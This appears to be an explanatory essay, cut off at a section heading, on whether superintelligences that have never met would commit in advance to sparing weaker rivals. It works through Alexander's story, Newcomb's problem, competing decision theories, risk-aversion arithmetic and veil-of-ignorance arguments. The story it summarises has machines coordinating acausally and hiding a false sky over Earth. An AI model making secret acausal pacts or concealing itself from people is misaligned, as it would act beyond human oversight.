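# Bargains between superintelligences that have not met, and the case for committing to mercy in advance

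## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an agent far more capable than humans at pursuing its goals. If the universe produces more than one, two with different goals may meet, and the stronger could destroy the weaker or take everything it has. Writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, have asked whether each would benefit from adopting a merciful policy before they meet, while neither knows which is stronger. An agent with such a policy leaves weaker agents alive with some resources, or serves their goals to some degree, even though they could not force it to. The case for mercy rests on self-interest, so if it works, it should work even between agents that care nothing for each other. It draws on game theory, a philosophical dispute about prediction and choice that began in 1969, and fiction and forum posts, where several of the arguments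 first appeared.

### Alexander's story

Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, is an early statement of the bargain. The essayist Gwern Branwen's *'Sci-Fi' directory* lists a version titled "Fermi Paradox" under 2011, and Alexander reposted the story in 2017.

The story begins more than two billion years ago, when a machine called 9-tsiak wakes up in the core of a galaxy. A biological species on a dying planet built it to maximise a variable, A. Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak works out that it is in danger. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and a rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead in resources. The rival would have its own goal and would see 9-tsiak as a nuisance. 9-tsiak puts the probability of its destruction at close to 1.

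9-tsiak cannot win, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons that ruin whole regions of space, and an enemy might grant concessions to avoid them. It reasons that if it is going to negotiate a surrender eventually, it may as well do so now. It has no way to contact the rival, so it walls off part of its own mind and simulates the oldest and strongest superintelligence in existence there. This is what it fears most, and it begins the negotiation by threatening it.

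The simulated rival replies that it is scared too. 9-tsiak finds this illogical, since by construction the rival has nobody above it. But the rival had no better evidence on waking than 9-tsiak has. Only one superintelligence can be first, so every one of them, including the first, should think it probably isn't. The oldest therefore also spends its first milliseconds working out how to surrender to one that might be older.

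The rival illustrates this with a simplified case of two stars a thousand light years apart. Their civilisations are at about the same stage of development, and each sees the other only as it was a thousand years earlier. A superintelligence comes into being at one star. It may be the first, or the other star may have produced one in the last thousand years that has not arrived yet, in which case the newcomer is doomed. The two possible machines therefore agree, without exchanging a signal, that whichever turns out stronger will protect the other's values, so long as this is not too inconvenient. Some pairs might go as far as a values handshake, an agreement to pursue a weighted combination of their goals. In other pairs the stronger might just leave the weaker alone in its own star system. The rival reckons that each machine swaps a fifty per cent chance of annihilation for near-certain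 survival and gives up little in return. 9-tsiak accepts, and widens the deal by committing to compromise with every superintelligence it meets that has made the same commitment.

The rival also wants 9-tsiak to spare civilisations that have not yet built a superintelligence, because the rival will never exist if 9-tsiak wipes out the species that would have built it. 9-tsiak objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage. The rival answers that, if it does come to exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not made this promise. 9-tsiak points out that the rival would gain nothing by then from carrying out the threat. The rival replies by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about whether to pay for a rescue once one is already safe. 9-tsiak gives in and agrees to send no signals into inhabited systems and to hide its engineering from them.

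The last scene takes place on Earth in 2114. A man asks the Demiurge, a superintelligence that has existed for only sixty years, why humans never found any trace of aliens in such an old universe. The Demiurge answers that it was the cause. The reader gathers that older machines had kept away from Earth and put a false sky over it because of what humans might one day build.

An obvious weakness in the story's argument is that 9-tsiak never meets its rival. It talks to a model that it built, and accepts terms because the model proposes them. If the model is wrong about how a real rival would reason, 9-tsiak has bound itself and got nothing in return. Alexander can stipulate that the model is right, but anyone who uses the argument outside fiction has to explain why it would be.

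### The rule, and two ways of agreeing to it

Without the weapons and the false sky, the bargain is that whichever side is stronger spares the other.

Only half of this rule takes effect. In an ordinary trade, both parties give something. Here the stronger party gives and the weaker receives, and the weaker contributes only what it would have done had things gone the other way. According to the entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, such trade works only if the weaker side can still do something worthwhile for the stronger. A machine on the point of defeat can do nothing worthwhile for the victor, but earlier, when it might still have won, it could offer a policy for how it would act if it won.

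An acausal deal is one of two ways two agents might come to share the rule. It is a bargain in which each side keeps its part because it predicts the other's policy, without communication or enforcement. The parties need not be alike or want similar things, and on LessWrong's account they may not even have direct evidence that the other exists. Each side knows that the other can foresee whether it will cooperate and will act accordingly, which gives it a reason to cooperate without reputation or retaliation. A plan to agree and then cheat at the last moment fails because a good enough predictor foresees the cheating too.

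Alexander described a mechanism in a later, half-joking essay, *The Hour I First Believed*, which he published on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day 2018. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a computer that runs a perfect simulation of the other's brain, and each must choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other. If each merely looks up the other's plan and responds to it, both betray. So the first player thinks of an offer instead. The second can read the offer in the simulation of the first and think of a reply, which the first can read in the same way. Each can check that the other would accept the deal and stick to it, and then both cooperate. The deal is called "acausal" because no information ever leaves either room.

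An open deal, as used here, is a standing offer with fixed terms that agents can learn from an announcement or work out by reasoning. Any agent can join by adopting the terms, without choosing a partner in advance, and it benefits if it later meets a stronger agent that has also adopted them. An announcement also creates an ordinary causal link, because others can read it and respond. The two kinds of deal overlap when nobody announces the terms and each agent works them out alone, since each then has to predict that others have worked out the same ones.

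9-tsiak moves from one kind to the other within a single conversation, when it simulates one particular rival and comes away with a promise to all comers. Andrew Critch, a researcher who has proved theorems about this sort of cooperation, argues in *Acausal normalcy* that the simulation is unnecessary. A simulation of someone who is simulating you must contain a further simulation, and so on, whereas a written argument or proof about the other party can avoid this regress with far less computation. He also thinks a civilisation does better to ask which norms a great many others would find agreeable than to seek one-to-one trades. This makes an open deal look more practical than Alexander's duel of simulations, but Critch does not claim that it makes one likely. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically.

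The exact wording of an open deal matters more than the story suggests. 9-tsiak first promises to compromise with every superintelligence *that has promised the same*. When it sums up its commitments a minute later, it drops the condition and promises to compromise with all existing superintelligences. The second wording makes it an unconditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates whatever the other does, and a selfish rival has no reason to offer such an agent anything in return.

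### Utility and the prisoner's dilemma

Decision theorists represent an agent's goals by a utility, a number for each outcome that is higher the more the agent wants it. For 9-tsiak the number would follow the value of A. An agent seldom knows which outcome it will get, so it compares its options by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state if act) × U(act in that state)

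The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the formula with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not bother. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. The formula avoids this mistake by using the probability of passing *if* he studies. That "if" is hard to interpret, and most of the disagreement below is about it.

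In the prisoner's dilemma the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting. In the version that Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives, both serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three. Subtracting the years from three turns sentences into utilities, with the row player's number first:

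| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The game is one-shot, meaning they play it once, so neither can punish the other in a later round.

The mercy bargain has a similar shape if one reads "cooperate" as "have a policy of sparing the weaker". Such a policy costs its owner something whenever the owner wins, and the benefit goes entirely to the other side. Taken alone, then, each agent would save by dropping it. If both drop it, each loses everything in the case where it turns out weaker. (Whether a given machine would really rank the four outcomes in this order depends on its goals and on what sparing costs, which is a question about the gain from agreeing early.)

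Suppose the two players are identical copies and know it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work through the standard reasoning. If the other copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting wins for every value of p. Yet two identical deterministic agents cannot choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, and the standard reasoning leads to the worse one. Soares and Fallenstein add that the copies need not be perfect. If the other player matches one's choice 90 per cent of the time, and the calculation takes this into account, cooperating brings 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the match rate is above 75 per cent.

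### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict appears in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents it can't see. The agent may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

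| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one. The money is already in place or absent, so this seems to settle the question in favour of two-boxing.

The opposing argument starts from the predictor's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the predictor has guessed right, whichever choice the agent makes. A forum post, *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb’s Problem*, writes out the two sums:

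EV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EV(both boxes) = p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. One-boxing has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

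The arithmetic is correct, but a two-boxer will reject its setup, because it lets the probability that the box is full vary with the agent's choice even though the predictor has already gone. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between copies is Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's choice in place of the predictor's guess. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make this easy to see with the payoffs in the table above. Each copy gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two superintelligences that predict each other across a thousand light years are in much the same position, so arguments about Newcomb's problem are relevant to them.

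### Three theories of choice

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best. A causal decision theorist reads "P(state if act)" as the probability that the act would bring the state about or leave it in place. In Newcomb's problem the choice cannot affect the prediction, so the chance that the box is full is some number q either way, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. A causal agent also defects against its own copy. The theory's defenders know that one-boxers end up richer, but they answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. Many also grant that an agent with advance warning should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. This leaves room for precommitment, which means fixing one's future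 action now, so that it will be carried out even if it then looks like the worse choice. A causal agent might therefore join an announced mercy deal if joining would cause others to treat it better. It has no such reason to commit to mercy towards a rival that it cannot influence.

Evidential decision theory takes "P(state if act)" to be an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of the state given that one has performed the act. One-boxing is good news about the contents of the box, so the evidential agent one-boxes, and it cooperates with its copy for the same reason. It could treat its own mercy as evidence that other agents who reason similarly are merciful. The standard objection is that an act can be good news without causing a good result. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer.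 Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, although abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Some evidential theorists have amended the theory to avoid this result, but the amended theory recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidential agents win in Newcomb cases does not vindicate their theory, because the success does not generalise.

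Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. *Cheating Death in Damascus* traces the line from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 to functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other's result. An agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it are related in the same way, so an agent that imagines choosing differently should imagine the prediction differing too. Such an agent one-boxes and cooperates with its copy. It also smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not compute its decision.

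The example in this literature closest to the mercy bargain involves two calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding them on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, and suggest that two species might also arrive independently at the same decision theory. That would be a case of dependence, which holds when another agent's behaviour would differ if one's own policy differed, whether through causation, prediction or shared reasoning. But the theory has a gap here. To weigh its options, the agent must ask what would follow if a fixed function gave an output it does not in fact give, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Some critics reject the theory's aim altogether. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher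 Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and holds that taking both is rational, even though nearly everyone who does so leaves with only $1,000.

### What the bargain needs

Two conditions must hold for the rule to serve both parties. First, each must expect to gain from agreeing early, judged by its own utility function and its beliefs about its chances of being the stronger. A machine that already knows it will win has nothing to gain by agreeing. Second, the winner must stay bound by its promise even though, by the time the promise falls due, it knows it has won and can only lose by sparing the other.

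The argument for mercy requires the decisions of strangers to depend on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this dependence was stipulated by making the players copies, but two superintelligences with different makers and different goals are not copies. Unless a rival would show no mercy if one showed none oneself, the calculation with 2p and 2p + 1 still applies, and each superintelligence does better without the policy.

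A promise also needs a rule on who it covers. 9-tsiak's first promise protects only superintelligences that have promised the same, which leaves out its own makers, who never simulated anybody. Its second promise, made under threat, includes species that have built nothing yet.

Finally, both sides must be able to identify the same terms. In Alexander's story the stronger party protects the weaker "insofar as it isn't dreadfully inconvenient", and two strangers could read that phrase very differently. Some terms are definite, such as leaving the loser one star system, or mixing the two sides' goals in proportion to each side's chance of winning a war, which in Alexander's later essay gives 60 parts paperclips to 40 parts thumbtacks. But if two machines each settle on a different one of these, they have no agreement, even though both have resolved to be merciful.

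## What each side gains by agreeing before it knows who is stronger

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Once it has struck, no insurer will sell cover for the damage. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, uses this example to argue that some deals have to happen early or not at all.

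In the mercy bargain, two superintelligences insure each other, without a third party, against turning out to be the weaker one. The stronger one gives up some of what it could have taken and the weaker one benefits, so neither has to hand anything over in advance.

### The premium and the payout

Let the resources at stake add up to 1, and let p be an agent's chance of being the stronger. If neither side is merciful, the stronger takes everything. If both are, the stronger leaves the weaker a share s and keeps 1 − s. With u(x) as the utility of holding a share x, the policy pays when

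p·u(1−s) + (1−p)·u(s) > p·u(1) + (1−p)·u(0)

The left side is an agent's expected utility if both have the policy, and the right side is its expected utility if neither does.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the utility function u. If u(x) = √x, for example, an agent always prefers more to less, but each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. A quarter of the resources is worth half as much to it as the whole, and a hundredth is worth a tenth as much. Economists call such an agent risk-averse, because it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

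Suppose the odds are even and the winner leaves the loser 1 per cent. The winner's utility drops from 1 to about 0.995, while the loser's rises from 0 to 0.1. Before the outcome is known, each agent's expected utility therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.547. The same figures show whether the bargain really has the shape of a prisoner's dilemma. These are the expected utilities of one agent ("you") in the four possible cases:

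| | Other has the policy | Other lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **You have the policy** | 0.547 | 0.497 |
| **You lack the policy** | 0.550 | 0.500 |

The choice is a prisoner's dilemma, though the temptation to drop the policy is small. An agent gains 0.0025 by dropping it, whatever the other does, but if both drop it, each loses about 0.047. The insurance formula compares only the case where both keep the policy with the case where both drop it. That comparison is the relevant one only if neither agent would drop the policy without the other doing the same.

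### Why a likely winner might agree to a little

An agent that expects to win has less use for insurance. With p = 0.99 and a 1 per cent share for the loser, the deal is worth 0.986 to it, against 0.99 without one, so it refuses. But if the loser's share is only 0.01 per cent, the deal is worth 0.99005, and the agent accepts.

Rearranging the formula shows why the smaller share succeeds. Let c be the utility that the winner gives up, u(1) − u(1−s), and let b be the utility that the loser gains, u(s) − u(0). The policy pays when

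b / c > p / (1−p)

The right side is the odds of winning, which are 99 to 1 for this agent. With a 1 per cent share, the loser gains 0.1 and the winner gives up about 0.005, a ratio of roughly 20, which is too low. With a 0.01 per cent share, the loser gains 0.01 and the winner gives up about 0.00005, a ratio of about 200, which is more than the 99 required. The ratio rises because making the share a hundred times smaller divides the winner's loss by about a hundred but the loser's gain by only ten.

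The same calculation gives the largest share an agent with this utility function would accept, and the share it would choose if it could set the terms alone:

| Chance of being the stronger | Share it would choose | Largest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 0.999 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% |

The likely loser is easier to satisfy. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, its prospects without a deal are worth 0.01, and a policy that leaves the loser 0.01 per cent nearly doubles this to 0.0199. It would of course like more. (How the two settle on one figure is a problem of choosing terms.)

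Even a share that sounds insulting could be very large, since 0.01 per cent of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is ten million stars. The most modest term in Alexander's story leaves the loser a single star system. An agent with square-root utility would agree to that if it thought its chance of losing was above roughly 1.6 in a million.

This result depends on how steeply √x rises near zero, which makes the first small amount of resources far more valuable than the last. As the share shrinks, the ratio b/c approaches the value of the first unit divided by the value of the last. For √x that ratio grows without limit, so an agent that isn't certain of winning always gains by agreeing to some small enough share. An agent that values the first unit only 20 times as much as the last would refuse every share, however small, once its odds of winning passed 20 to 1, a chance of about 95 per cent. Some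 goals also can't be advanced at all without a minimum amount of resources. If a machine could do nothing useful with less than 1 per cent, a promise of 0.01 per cent would be worthless to it.

### Agents that value every unit equally

Now suppose utility is proportional to resources, so u(x) = x. The formula becomes p(1−s) + (1−p)s > p, which simplifies to s(1 − 2p) > 0. An agent gains from the policy only if p, its chance of being the stronger, is below one half. If two agents hold the same beliefs, their chances add up to one, so they cannot both be below one half. At even odds both agents are indifferent, and otherwise the favourite refuses. Making the share smaller doesn't help, because the loser always gains exactly what the winner gives up.

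A reader of Alexander's story on Slate Star Codex, aphyer, objected that it implicitly assumes diminishing returns. In aphyer's example, a machine whose utility is linear in the number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of them to the certainty of half a universe.

The economist Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that a utility function expresses how much importance someone attaches to various goals, even though we estimate it from choices between gambles. His example is a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The man may need $1,000 very badly and hardly notice the loss of $5, so we need not suppose that he enjoys risk. On this reading, the linear paperclip machine turns down the deal because it values the trillionth paperclip exactly as much as the first, not because it is reckless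 or likes gambling, and more caution would only get it fewer paperclips on average.

Alexander never says whether 9-tsiak's utility rises in proportion to A or levels off, so readers can't tell whether the bargain is good for 9-tsiak.

If 9-tsiak's utility is linear, its pessimism about being the first doesn't rescue the deal, even though it seems to put p far below one half. Two linear agents that both underrated their chances would both want the policy. But 9-tsiak is pessimistic because there are many possible rivals, and with more rivals the strongest must also give away more. Suppose ten machines have equal chances and the strongest leaves 1 per cent to each of the other nine. A linear machine then has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 91 per cent and a nine-in-ten chance of getting 1 per cent, which averages to 0.1, exactly what it had without the deal. With square-root utility, the same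 policy raises each machine's expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.185. More rivals therefore make the deal more attractive to risk-averse agents, but not to linear ones.

The most direct reply is that returns may diminish. Aphyer granted that a paperclip maximiser with logarithmic utility would have far more reason to negotiate. Whether real superintelligences would have such goals depends on who makes them and how, and the story's argument gives no reason to expect one sort of goal over the other.

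Both sides can also gain when only one has diminishing returns. Forethought illustrates this with Annie, who values every unit equally, and Bob, who has logarithmic utility. Each will have 100 units in a rich future and 10 in a poor one, and the two futures are equally likely. Bob buys insurance from Annie by agreeing to pay her 30 units in the rich future in return for 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls, but his outcomes vary less, and by his own standards his prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

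Something similar could happen between a superintelligence with linear utility and one with square-root utility, if each is equally likely to win. Suppose the linear machine promises to leave its rival 10 per cent if it wins, and the rival promises to leave it 20 per cent. The linear machine's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and its rival's from 0.5 to about 0.605. But the two make different promises, so this bargain departs from the simple rule that whoever wins spares the other on the same terms.

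Linear agents can also gain from identical promises if satisfying both their goals takes few extra resources. The forum post *Acausal trade* describes an ideal case, in which one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both decide to make green staples. Suppose that meeting both wishes at once uses up 1 per cent of the resources, whoever does the work. Each agent then gets 0.99 of what it could have had, whether it wins or loses. Without the deal, its expected share equals its chance of winning, so the deal benefits any agent for which that chance is below 99 per cent, even if the agent is not risk-averse. In *Moral Trade*, Ord makes a similar point about people with different moral views, who can exchange goods or services in ways that both sides think make the world better.

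Alexander's story relies on this reply too, but the reply is overstated. The simulated rival argues that a values handshake benefits both sides because most value systems are not diametrically opposed. Direct opposition is the worst case. If one machine wants as many staples as possible, the other wants as few as possible, and each gains exactly what the other loses, no policy can improve both their prospects when they agree on the odds. But a handshake can also fail to benefit both sides when their goals are not opposed. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser don't object to each other's products, but they need the same metal. If both are linear, each tonne is worth as much to the one that receives it as to the one that gives it up, so the handshake leaves at least one of them no better off. For linear agents, the case for mercy requires goals like staples and greenness, and nobody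 knows how common such pairs would be among superintelligences.

### Forethought's model of two great powers

In one paper, Forethought works through a hypothetical bargain of this kind between the United States and China, shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. Each country has 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, u(r) = log₁₀(r), so every tenfold increase is worth the same, whether it is from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

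At even odds, the gamble gives a utility of 4 or 0, which averages to 2, the same as the utility of 100 units. Each power would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 to the gamble. An even split would give each of them 5,000, fifty times as much.

At other odds, a power with chance p of winning values its gamble at 10^(4p) units, and its rival values its own at 10^(4(1−p)). Whatever remains of the 10,000 after both have received these amounts is the surplus from the deal:

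S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Chance that one named side wins | Surplus as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as p lies between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside this range a deal is still possible, but only with an uneven split. At p = 0.99, the favourite would insist on at least 91 per cent, while the other side would settle for about 0.01 per cent.

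The large gain at even odds depends partly on the single unit that the model leaves to the loser. With logarithmic utility, the value of an even gamble is the geometric mean of its two outcomes, here the square root of 10,000 × 1, or 100 units. If the loser kept 100 units, each power would value the gamble at 1,000 units. If the loser kept nothing, its utility would be minus infinity, and each power would prefer any deal that left it something to a gamble with any chance of losing. Logarithmic utility is therefore an awkward fit for two superintelligences, one of which may destroy the other completely. Square-root utility is easier to use in that case because it gives annihilation a utility of 0.

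Forethought's deal also asks for more than mercy does. Under an even split, the side that would have won gives up half of everything. Under a merciful policy it first wins and then leaves a little behind. With Forethought's numbers, a policy of leaving the loser 100 units, or 1 per cent, raises the value of each side's position at even odds from 100 units to about 995. That is far less than 5,000, but the policy appeals to a much wider range of agents. A power with a 99 per cent chance of winning would refuse to split evenly, yet it would accept the 1 per cent policy, which gives it a utility of about 3.976 against 3.96 without a deal. (The square-root agent turned down the same 1 per cent, so a good deal hangs on exactly how fast returns diminish.)

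Mercy also works better than a fixed division when both sides are overconfident. Forethought assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If each believed that it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand about 6,310 guaranteed units, and no division of 10,000 units could satisfy both. Both would still prefer the 1 per cent policy, because each would expect a utility of about 3.896 with it and 3.8 without it.

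Forethought also has a precise argument for agreeing early. Let p be the current shared estimate. A rational estimate has no predictable drift, since anyone who expected it to rise tomorrow should raise it today. News will therefore push p up or down, but its average stays where it is. The surplus, plotted against p, is a hill with its top at one half, and it curves downwards everywhere. On such a curve, moving away from a point by equal steps in both directions always loses more on one side than it gains on the other. (The general form of this fact is Jensen's inequality.)

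If the odds start even, news that moves p to 0.9 or 0.1 cuts the surplus from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent. Waiting also lowers the expected surplus when one side is already well ahead. Suppose p is 0.9 and tomorrow's news will move it to 0.99 or 0.81 with equal chances. The surplus will then be about 8.8 per cent or 82.6 per cent, an average of less than 46 per cent, compared with 60 per cent today.

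This loss doesn't fall equally on the two sides. If they have fixed in advance how to divide the surplus, the weaker side wants to sign now and the leader has a reason to hold out. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share in return for signing early. Delay would destroy part of the surplus, so the extra share can come out of what an early deal saves.

But the parties in this model are states that can talk. They can compare estimates, negotiate the split, inspect each other's facilities and set up ways to enforce what they sign. Two superintelligences that have never met can't do any of this. The model gives a good idea of how much they might gain from a deal, but it doesn't explain how they would reach one.

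The age of the universe also gives a superintelligence important evidence about its chances as soon as it wakes up. Another Slate Star Codex reader, Eponymous, observed that a machine born early is more likely to be older than those it later meets, and so has more to gain from refusing a bargain. Eponymous expected any stable bargain to give older machines a larger share, and the oldest to end up with the whole surplus as machines became better at estimating their chances and less averse to risk. A third reader, Naclador, concluded that a very early superintelligence would have little incentive to commit to anything.

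Naclador's conclusion is right for agents that compete for the same resources and whose utility is linear in those resources, but too strong for other agents. A machine with square-root utility that puts its chance of being the stronger at 99.9 per cent would still give up a tiny share of its resources to insure against being the weaker. Eponymous does identify a real difficulty, which is that the bargain works best between machines that are equally ignorant of which is stronger. A machine that can work out when it was built by observing the sky is slightly less ignorant than its younger rivals need it to be.

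### Two other uses of the veil of ignorance

Philosophers and economists studied agreements made in ignorance long before anyone applied the idea to superintelligences. In the best-known version, from *Justice as Fairness*, the political philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, wealth, intelligence or strength, or even what they want out of life.

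Rawls had a moral reason for hiding so much. In older social contract theories such as John Locke's, the parties know who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the rich and powerful can then use their "threat advantage" to extract better terms, and so Locke's contract leaves political rights with a small class of propertied men. Behind the veil, nobody can tailor the principles to their own position. Rawls thought people there would judge each possible society by its worst-off member (the maximin rule). They would therefore accept economic inequalities only if these left the worst-off better off than under any alternative.

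Harsanyi used a similar device in 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published his, and reached a different conclusion. His chooser assumes a 1/n chance of being each of the n members of society and maximises expected utility, so the best society is the one with the highest average utility.

Harsanyi thought that maximin led to absurd decisions. He imagines someone in New York who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash and kill them, so maximin requires the New York job, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job. Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no evidence from which to derive probabilities. Harsanyi replied that people's choices imply probabilities even if they don't state any. If someone can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if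 the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they think is at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were almost certain.

A superintelligence that followed maximin would compare only the worst cases, which are 0 without mercy and s with it, for any share s up to a half. It would therefore join the bargain at any odds and with any utility function, and it would want the loser to get half, even if it had a 99.9999 per cent chance of winning. This answers aphyer's linear objection, but only if the machine has the attitude that Harsanyi mocked in the man who won't fly to Chicago. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has defended a middle position that gives extra weight to worse positions without ignoring the rest. An agent that treated a 50 per cent chance of losing as though it were 60 per cent would agree to mercy even with linear utility.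 Buchak's view relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, a philosophical paper accepted in 2024, calls untenable.

If superintelligences maximise expected utility, they follow Harsanyi's decision rule, but they would use different probabilities. Harsanyi distinguishes people's personal preferences, which favour their own interests, from their moral preferences, which they form by making a serious effort to ignore their actual position and assuming an equal chance, 1/n, of being in any of the n positions. A selfish machine would instead use whatever probability of winning its evidence supports. With two parties and square-root utility, Harsanyi's chooser would leave the loser half of everything, while a selfish machine with a 99 per cent chance of winning would leave it 0.01 per cent.

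Harsanyi's chooser must imagine having another person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and must compare the resulting utilities with its own. He thought this possible because the same basic psychological laws govern all human preferences. A machine that maximises A and one that makes paperclips have no obvious equivalent. The mercy bargain doesn't need the comparison, because each side checks only whether its own prospects improve. For the same reason, the bargain isn't guaranteed to maximise total welfare, however that is defined.

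The bargain differs more from Rawls's contract, whose parties don't know their own goals. 9-tsiak knows from its first milliseconds that it wants A. Different makers might have given it another goal, but by the time it can reason about this, insuring against having the wrong goal would do nothing for A. So it insures only against being the weaker side. Like Rawls's parties, those who make the mercy bargain are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "mutually disinterested", meaning that they pursue their own aims and have no wish to benefit one another.

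Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the longer paper, suggests that deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit instead of bargaining power. This is true at even odds, but less so as the odds become more uneven. The longer paper accepts that its parties are behind only a partial veil of ignorance. In the mercy bargain, the machine with the better chance of winning can insist on a smaller share for the loser, which is the kind of advantage that Rawls designed his veil to remove. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory. If so, settling their dispute wouldn't tell two selfish machines what terms to adopt, because the machines might not hold either ideal.

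Rawls's agreement is also hypothetical. Critics such as Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. Rawls's answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the contract creates no new obligations and only helps people work out what they already believe about justice. That answer doesn't help a defeated superintelligence, which needs the winner to have actually adopted the policy. Rawls could also assume that people normally have a sense of justice and will want to comply once they know their place in society. The insurance formula depends on the winner keeping the bargain but gives the winner no motive to do so.

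## Keeping the promise after turning out to be the stronger

Once a superintelligence knows that it is the stronger, its chance of winning, p, is 1, and the insurance formula reduces to u(1−s) > u(1). That is false for any share s above zero, so the winner now gives up s by sparing the loser and gets nothing in return. The loser can't retaliate, and if the victory is final, there is no later rival to impress.

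If each machine can foresee that the other would abandon its policy of mercy after winning, the bargain fails in advance, because neither can rely on the other's promise and neither has a reason to make one. Agents can gain from this insurance against losing only if they would still spare the loser when they have nothing left to gain by it.

### The hitchhiker

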